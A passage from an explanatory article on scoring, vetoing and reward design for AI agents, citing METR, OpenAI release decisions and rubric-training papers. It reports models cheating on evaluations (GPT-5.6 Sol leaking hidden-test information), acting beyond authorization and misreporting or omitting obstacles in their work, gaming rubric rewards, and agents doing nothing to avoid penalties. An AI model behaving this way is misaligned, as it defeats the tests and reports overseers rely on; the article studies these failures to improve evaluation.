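The first agent makes four small mistakes and the second, the one the researchers were worried about, causes one disaster, but both score 0.99. A company that required a safety score of at least 0.98 would accept all three agents.

The severity component can also mislead on its own. It equals 1 minus the average severity, so the second agent gets 0 and the third gets 0.56, although the third did the same serious harm and broke the rules three more times. In the actual tests, most models scored well on severity. The researchers correctly conclude that most violations were minor, and they warn that even a few severe ones can do great damage.

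Different weights would help only partly. With the paper's weights, one high-severity violation counts as much as four low ones, so a company that considers an unauthorized payment a thousand times worse than a small slip would have to change them. Setting a separate limit on the rate of high-severity violations is simpler. The paper's charts for tau-bench already count violations by severity. They also show that the newest models break the rules much less often, though wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation. These findings come from an LLM judge, which the researchers list as a limitation.

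The strictness of the limit should depend on what the agent may do without asking. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies require minimum safety and consistency before moving an agent from a pilot to production, and that the requirements rise with its autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working on its own. The valve agent might therefore be good enough to draft reports that the purchasing manager checks, but not to place the orders.

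### Three results from one set of runs

A suite-level result can also depend on how the evaluator counts disqualified runs. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the agent succeeds at half the time, not how long the agent runs.

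METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

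| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

In an invented example, an agent makes ten attempts at a long task. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure (2 of 10), 40% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts (2 of 5) and 70% if cheating counts as success (7 of 10).

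METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which amounts to a veto on each run. This measures how often the agent does the work within the rules. It may underestimate what the agent can do, because an agent that cheated might have completed the task honestly if cheating had been impossible.

Discarding the runs assumes that the agent would have done about as well on those attempts as on the honest ones. This assumption is doubtful if the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck. If it cheats on all ten attempts at a task, no runs are left to score. This happened to METR on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

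If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the agent gets the grading software to accept its work, which is of little use to a company that wants working code.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. They depend heavily on which runs it identified as cheating, and it believes prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator in this position should publish all three results along with the cheating rate.

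The low figure is the cautious choice for a company that wants to use the agent, but it could be reckless for someone deciding whether a model is too capable to release safely, because a run counted as a failure may hide a real ability. METR judged that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, but based this on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

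### What zero failures can show

Suppose the company tests its agent and finds no disqualifying failures at all. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

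p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

300 clean runs are barely enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, since about one in 20 agents with that rate would complete them all without a failure. A verifier that misses failures raises the upper bound on the failure rate. If it catches only 90% of them, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (0.9 × 300), or about 1.1%, so 300 runs that look clean can't rule out a 1% rate. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 orders a year would have 100 disqualifying failures.

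The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. Running 30 tasks ten times each gives 300 runs, but if an agent's failures depend mostly on the task, the company learns little more than it would from 30 runs, and the bound is closer to 9.5%. The 26 airline tasks in the reliability paper, run five times each, have the same limitation. Any bound is also too optimistic if the test tasks are easier than the real work.

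Retesting can invalidate the bound. An agent with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of a clean batch of 100 runs. If the developers make a trivial change and retest each time a batch fails, the chance of a clean batch within three tries is about 75%. The company should report every batch, and a new version should start a fresh count only if the change addresses the failure.

### What to report

The evaluator should give the people who decide on the release four results, none of which can stand in for another. In this invented example, an agent has done 400 different tasks once each, and a person has confirmed every failure:

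| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Disqualifying failures | 6 of 380 runs, or 1.6% (95% interval 0.6% to 3.4%) |
| Score among clean runs | Mean of 0.84 over 374 runs |
| Verifier error | Caught 180 of 200 planted failures (85% to 93%) and wrongly flagged 12 of 300 clean runs (2% to 7%) |
| Coverage | 380 of 400 runs have a verdict (95%) |

The company has to compare the interval with the limit. If the limit is 2%, the estimate of 1.6% is below it, but the true rate could be as high as 3.4%, so the company has to test more or hold the release.

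Published rates often come without a confidence interval. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the startup Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the evaluation 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. Reporting this rate separately is good practice, but 0.8% could be one case in 125 runs or eight in 1,000, and one in 125 would be compatible with a true rate above 4%.

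The score among clean runs describes only the quality of the usable work, so it should always appear next to the failure rate.

Evaluators should report verifier error as two numbers, one for missed failures and one for false vetoes, because a single number can badly mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audits benchmarks including R-Judge, which asks models to decide whether records of agent runs are unsafe. A verifier that always answered "unsafe" would get an F1 score of 0.690 on R-Judge, ahead of five of the 21 real models, because F1 gives no direct credit for recognizing safe runs. When failures are rare, false flags can outnumber real failures, so the failure rate should include only confirmed failures.

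Coverage shows how much the missing verdicts could change the result. If all 20 undecided runs were bad, the failure rate would be 6.5% instead of 1.6%. The same audit used this kind of calculation for InjecAgent, which tests whether malicious instructions in an agent's inputs can take control of it. The share of usable outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. If only 38.7% of a model's outputs were usable and it resisted 90% of the attacks in those, its overall resistance rate could be anywhere from 35% to 96%.

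The report also has to specify which failures the rate covers. The audit compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three safety benchmarks, which ranked them differently. Llama-3.1-8B did best on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and worst at recognizing harmless runs in R-Judge. AgentHarm's safety score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. A company that based its veto on this score might have to reconsider it when upgrading to a more capable model.

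### A release stopped on alignment results

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also said that it fell short in how it told users about its work. In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose its actions.

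NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in other ways, such as being less likely to give up when a task became hard, but that these gains were not enough. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* adds that it did worse than earlier versions on key safety measures, and that OpenAI would keep the underlying model for further training. All three accounts draw on the same Wall Street Journal report, so they don't confirm one another.

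The decision looks like a release-level veto, since better work on hard tasks didn't compensate for unauthorized actions and misleading reports. But the news accounts include no failure rates or threshold, and Jain also spoke of "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. A weighted judgement that emphasized these two faults enough would have produced the same result.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, nearly two months after holding back the earlier model, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety documentation for the release, has a section called "Blocker Deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the card's summary, where OpenAI reports that the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations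 but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

So OpenAI released a model that had become worse, on at least one measure, in one of the two areas that had stopped GPT-6.1. The two decisions may be consistent, since failing to report an obstacle can be less serious than misreporting an action, and the new model may have been well within a limit that the old one exceeded. OpenAI may also have accepted the fault in return for better work elsewhere. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need the limit, the date OpenAI set it, and both models' failure rates on the same test.

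## When agents are trained or selected on the score

Developers also use scores to pick the best of several runs and to train the next version of an agent. Both uses favour whatever scores highest, so a failure can become more common if runs that contain it still score well.

Suppose the supplier agent invents a certificate in 10% of its reports. Those reports score 0.75, like Run A, and the others score 0.705, like Run B. If the company has the agent write eight reports and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will keep a report with an invented certificate 57% of the time (1 − 0.9^8), because that is how often at least one of the eight contains one. A veto that catches 90% of fabrications lowers this to about 8%, which is still much higher than the 1% for a single report.

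Training goes further because it changes how often the agent fabricates in the first place. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score used in this way is the reward. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each task several times, and each attempt gets an advantage:

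advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

In a weighted sum, an agent earns the same points for meeting a criterion however hard that criterion is to meet. Finding a real certificate may take a long search, and writing a paragraph about packaging requires no search. If both earn the same points, training will tend to produce more paragraphs about packaging.

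### A medical model that scored higher and answered worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures this effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions that each came with a checklist of about 30 criteria. An LLM judge marked each criterion, and the reward was the weighted sum.

The researchers tested the model on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and reported two scores. Coverage uses detailed criteria for each conversation, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness uses criteria that physicians wrote and that were kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both.

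Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, so a developer who checked only coverage would have seen an improvement. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

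The researchers could have predicted this before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. The last two columns show the change under alternative rewards that group the criteria.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Rewritten groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
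| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer gained 7.3 points for mentioning an item and lost less than one for deleting the key advice, so it could do both and still score higher. Anyone planning to train on a rubric can run the same test first.

### Length, weights and grouping

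Longer answers don't explain the fall, because halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter and left appropriateness at 27.1. The choice of judge doesn't explain it either. GPT-5.6-luna ranked the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the two judges compared answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in 94% of the pairs it could decide and the other in 66%. A judge from the same family as the training judge also found a loss, but of only 8 points rather than 28.

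A KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour, restored most of the appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. The researchers also tripled the weight of the critical criteria, which were about one in seven of all criteria, but this didn't help, and appropriateness was 25.3. With 30 criteria, a tripled weight is still a small share of the total, so this doesn't test a weight large enough to fail an answer by itself.

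Their own method, ProRubric, changes how the criteria combine. A language model sorts them into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding what to do next. A group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

reward = (sum of the weights of the groups passed) ÷ (sum of all the weights).

Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, which cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

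Grouping criteria changes which improvements raise the score most. Suppose a model meets a group's three criteria with independent probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Its chance of passing the group, which requires meeting all three, is 0.081. Raising the probability for the hardest criterion from 0.1 to 0.2 adds another 0.081, but raising it for an easy one from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.009. In a weighted sum with equal weights, the two improvements would add the same amount.

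| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with a strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

ProRubric beat the weighted sum on both measures, but so did partial credit and a single overall mark, by almost the same amount. The experiment is therefore good evidence against scoring criteria separately and adding up the scores, but weak evidence for all-or-nothing groups. The researchers don't claim that the hard version is better either.

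The original criteria also lacked one requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With that criterion added, the ordinary weighted sum reached 34.2 on appropriateness, about as much as grouping the original criteria achieved.

### What ProRubric leaves unsolved

The untrained model is still well ahead of ProRubric on appropriateness, although it covers less. Fine-tuning the model on example answers, without any reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3 with about the same coverage as ProRubric, but the fine-tuned model did worse on some tests outside this task. ProRubric's lead over the weighted sum on appropriateness depends on the KL penalty. The lead was 10.8 points with no penalty, 20.1 when both used a moderate penalty, and only 4.3 when both used the strongest penalty, which kept both models close to the untrained model. The weighted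 sum with the strongest penalty scored 49.3 on appropriateness and 28.4 on coverage, while ProRubric with the moderate penalty scored 48.0 and 30.5.

All these results depend on model judges. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (0.62 versus 0.65 on the benchmark's measure). When the two judges worked without a rubric, they disagreed about whether ProRubric's answers were better than the untrained model's.

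An answer can also make up for failing one group by doing well on the others. In one training example, a person has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The group that requires the answer to recommend urgent care has a weight of 59 out of 233, so an answer that fails it can still earn 75% of the total reward by passing the other three groups. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, probably because extra material still earned points.

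The effect depends on the task. Training on a weighted sum lowered a similar measure of appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing.

These results all come from single answers, so the numbers may not carry over to agents. The incentive does, because an agent can also collect easy points, for instance by adding sections nobody requested. Unlike a longer answer, an agent can take harmful actions too. For a refund agent, a sensible group would include verifying the customer, staying under the refund limit and refunding the right order, so that a polite message couldn't make up for a skipped identity check.

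### Putting a veto in the reward

A veto can deter fabrication even if the verifier misses many cases. Suppose a report scores 0.60 if the agent admits it found no certificate and 0.80 if it invents one. If a detected invention loses 0.25 points, honesty scores higher on average only when the verifier catches more than 80% of inventions. If a veto instead reduces the score to zero, the verifier has to catch only more than 25%, because at 25% the average score for inventing a certificate is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60.

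*CARE* (Li, Song et al., 2026) uses a veto of this kind against answers that exploit the rubric. During training, an LLM judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the model has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a constraint. In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the criterion checked only that the answer was a script, and the model returned Python code. The judge added a constraint that the script had to be for a broadcast.

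The reward is

(share of criteria met) × (product of the constraint results),

where each constraint gives 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. One violation makes the whole reward zero.

Li and colleagues also tested a version without the veto, in which the constraints count only as ordinary criteria in the average. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on three general tests of answer quality and instruction following.

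| Training reward | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria, no added constraints | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Constraints in the average | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Constraints as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Constraints as vetoes, but no reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |

The veto did better than the average on all three tests. This is the most direct evidence here for using a veto in training, but gaps of one or two points could easily vary between training runs. The tests measure general quality, so they don't show how much the veto reduced violations.

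The last row shows the danger of vetoing for the wrong reason. When the judge had no reference answers, human reviewers agreed with only 67.1% of its decisions about exploitation, compared with 99.1% when it had them. The model trained with the judge that lacked reference answers did worse on two of the tests than one trained on the fixed criteria. Some of that loss may come from badly rewritten criteria, but Li and colleagues warn that a veto amplifies a mistaken constraint. They also cite *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) as an earlier effective use of a veto-style reward.

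### A mask for essential criteria

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide criteria into essential and additional ones for a model that answers questions about images. They multiply the weighted sum by a mask, which is zero if

- any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or
- at least two essential criteria score from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1.

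Otherwise the mask is 1. An answer can therefore fall partly short on at most one essential criterion. A second mask sets the reward to zero for faults such as endless repetition or mixing languages.

The first mask can reject an answer because of how other answers in its group scored. Before applying the mask, Yu and colleagues rescale the scores within each group to separate answers with similar scores. If three answers score 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 on an essential criterion and the threshold for rescaling is 0.5, the middle answer's score becomes 0.33 and the mask rejects it. The mask would have kept that answer if the 0.4 answer hadn't been in the group. This may be acceptable for ranking attempts during training, but a veto in an evaluation shouldn't depend on how other runs did.

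The full method raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with training only on whether the final answer was correct. This doesn't show that the veto helped, because the method also changed the criteria, the grading and the scaling, and the paper's ablation study tests the grading model rather than the mask.

### Penalties within one part of the score

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to the subject here because it trains agents that use tools. It scores the whole trajectory on four dimensions: safe choice of tools, safe tool arguments, a safe final response, and helpfulness. A model judges whether the agent refused, and programs check every other criterion. Each dimension normally gets a score from −1 to 1, and the reward is the weighted average of these scores, with small adjustments for incomplete runs and missing reasoning.

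Some criteria are strict, and breaking one gives the whole dimension a penalty score. An agent can't make up for this by meeting other criteria in the same dimension, but it can by scoring well in the other three. If the penalty were −1 and the weights were equal, an agent that used a forbidden tool and was otherwise perfect would get 0.5, while an agent that broke no strict rule but met 70% of the criteria in every dimension would get 0.4.

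Even so, the agents became much safer. For Qwen3-8B, the average risk score over four safety tests fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while tool-calling accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 79.5%. The paper's two ablation studies compare ways of weighting the dimensions and measure the effect of removing each dimension. They don't isolate the strict criteria, so it is unclear how much those contributed.

### When every attempt gets zero

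A hard veto can leave an agent with nothing to learn from. If all eight attempts in a group get zero, they all equal the group average, so every advantage is zero. Mistral-Large-3 had a gated success rate of 16% on the retail tasks in Cao and colleagues' audit. If that rate applied to every task and attempts were independent, all eight would fail in about 25% of groups (0.84^8). In practice the share would probably be higher, because some tasks are much harder than others.

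*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a version of ProRubric that merges all the criteria into one group. With this version, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets. Appropriateness stayed about the same, at 36.9, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5, which is consistent with a weaker learning signal.

Loye and colleagues also tested a coarser reward that multiplied a few yes-or-no checks, such as whether the agent used only safe tools and finished its run. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced average risk to 24.2%, a smaller improvement than their four-part score achieved. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the trained model's tool-calling accuracy fell to zero, as it did with two more random seeds. The four-part score didn't cause this collapse, but that score also covers more kinds of behaviour, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of all-or-nothing scoring.

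Giving failed attempts partial credit can create a different problem by reinforcing the failure. Suppose all eight supplier reports contain an invented certificate. If they keep their ordinary weighted scores, the most polished fabrication gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely. Giving all eight a zero would at least avoid this. If a developer wants to distinguish between failed attempts, the severity of the failure, such as the number of invented facts, is a better basis than the quality of the writing.

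### Learning the verifier's mistakes

A verifier's mistake in an ordinary evaluation affects only the runs where it occurs, but during training the model can learn to produce more of whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. The earlier calculation, in which catching 25% of fabrications was enough, assumed that the verifier caught every kind equally often. If it almost never catches invented quotations, the agent may switch from inventing certificates to inventing quotations.

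*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) found judges giving credit for content that wasn't in the response. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and a criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

To test how common this is, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content it required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. For comparison, when the researchers deleted only generic statements, the judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Deleting the required content therefore made the judges less likely to give credit, but they usually still gave it.

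Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B with each of these judges. The training reward rose, while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. A small scoring error can change what the model learns. If seven answers have a reward of 0.50 and an eighth has 0.55, the eighth has a positive advantage. But if the judge gave 0.10 of that reward for content missing from the answer, the true reward is 0.45 and the advantage should be negative.

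A false veto has a larger effect. If eight clean reports should each score 0.70 and the verifier wrongly gives one of them zero, that report gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets 0.38. Training then discourages whatever was distinctive about the rejected report, which may have been its extra detail.

Yu and colleagues measured how often their grading model wrongly credited bad answers. It was 95.0% accurate on normal answers, but it gave undeserved credit to 11.5% of answers with no final conclusion and 18.0% of answers that another model had written to fool it. Without a program to check the values the grading model extracted, these rates rose to 15.1% and 21.2%. Accuracy on normal answers hardly changed, so testing only those would have missed the difference.

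A fixed list of constraints can also become less useful as the model changes. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on fixed criteria did best after about 100 of the 300 training steps and then got worse. Developers may therefore need to revise the training rubric during training. They should keep the frozen list of vetoes for the final test separate, and preferably use a different verifier there, whose mistakes the agent hasn't had the chance to learn.

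### Saying less to avoid a veto

An agent can avoid unsupported claims by making fewer claims, and forbidden actions by doing nothing. In Loye and colleagues' results, a version of Qwen3-14B trained on pairs of better and worse runs had the lowest average risk for that model, 11.8%, but its tool-calling accuracy was 0.2%. They rightly treat this as a failed training run, although a safety score on its own would have ranked it first. Their reward also subtracts 0.6 if the agent leaves out its reasoning, to stop it from skipping that step as a shortcut to meeting the safety constraints.

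The right penalty depends on how confident an agent should be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, saying "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. An agent with confidence p gains on average by answering if

p − (1 − p) × c > 0, or p > c ÷ (1 + c).

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the evaluator sets the right-hand side equal to t and solves for the penalty:

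c = t ÷ (1 − t).

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes this penalty. It is 1 at t = 0.5, 9 at t = 0.9 and 99 at t = 0.99. It grows without limit as t approaches 1, so no finite penalty makes an agent answer only when it is certain.

A reward of zero is a finite penalty too, because the agent loses only what the rest of its work would have earned. If a report is worth B without a certain claim and the claim would add v, including it is worthwhile when p × (B + v) is greater than B. The agent therefore needs a confidence above B ÷ (B + v), assuming the verifier catches every false claim. For a claim worth 0.05, this gives:

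| Score without the claim | Confidence needed to include it |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 93% |
| 0.30 | 86% |
| 0.10 | 67% |
| 0 | Any |

An agent with a good report should leave out a minor claim even if it is 90% sure. But an agent with nothing useful to report has no reason not to invent a certificate. To deter that, the evaluation has to either give fabrication a negative reward or give the agent some reward for honestly reporting that it found nothing. Rewarding honest reports would also encourage statements like the one in Run B.

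The strictest factuality reward gives 1 if every claim in a report has support and 0 otherwise. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, a report with 20 claims averages 0.67 and one with five averages 0.90, so the agent does better by writing very little. A graded reward equal to the share of supported claims averages 0.98 for both reports. This removes the incentive to write less, but one serious fabrication in a long report barely lowers the reward. False vetoes are more common in long reports, which gives an agent trained on the strict reward another reason to write short ones.

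Fan and Yoon use a graded cap instead of a veto. They cap the total reward at a score for how well the answer's claims are supported overall, so high marks on the criteria can't make up for unsupported claims elsewhere. An answer also earns credit for a criterion only if it contains the required content and supports it. Removing both checks lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score by 1.2 points on a difficult set of health questions, and a similar model's score by 2.6 points on questions about dental X-rays.

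They also reward useful information directly. A small reader model sees only the answer and uses it to respond to multiple-choice questions about the case. An answer with little information gets little reward, even if every word is true. With the full method, the reader got 34.9% of these questions right on the health set, compared with 31.1% after ordinary training with a fixed rubric. Part of the increase is expected because the method trains on this kind of question, and each result comes from a single training run. Fan and Yoon didn't test a version that gives zero for any unsupported claim, so their results don't show whether a hard veto would have made the answers less informative than the cap did.
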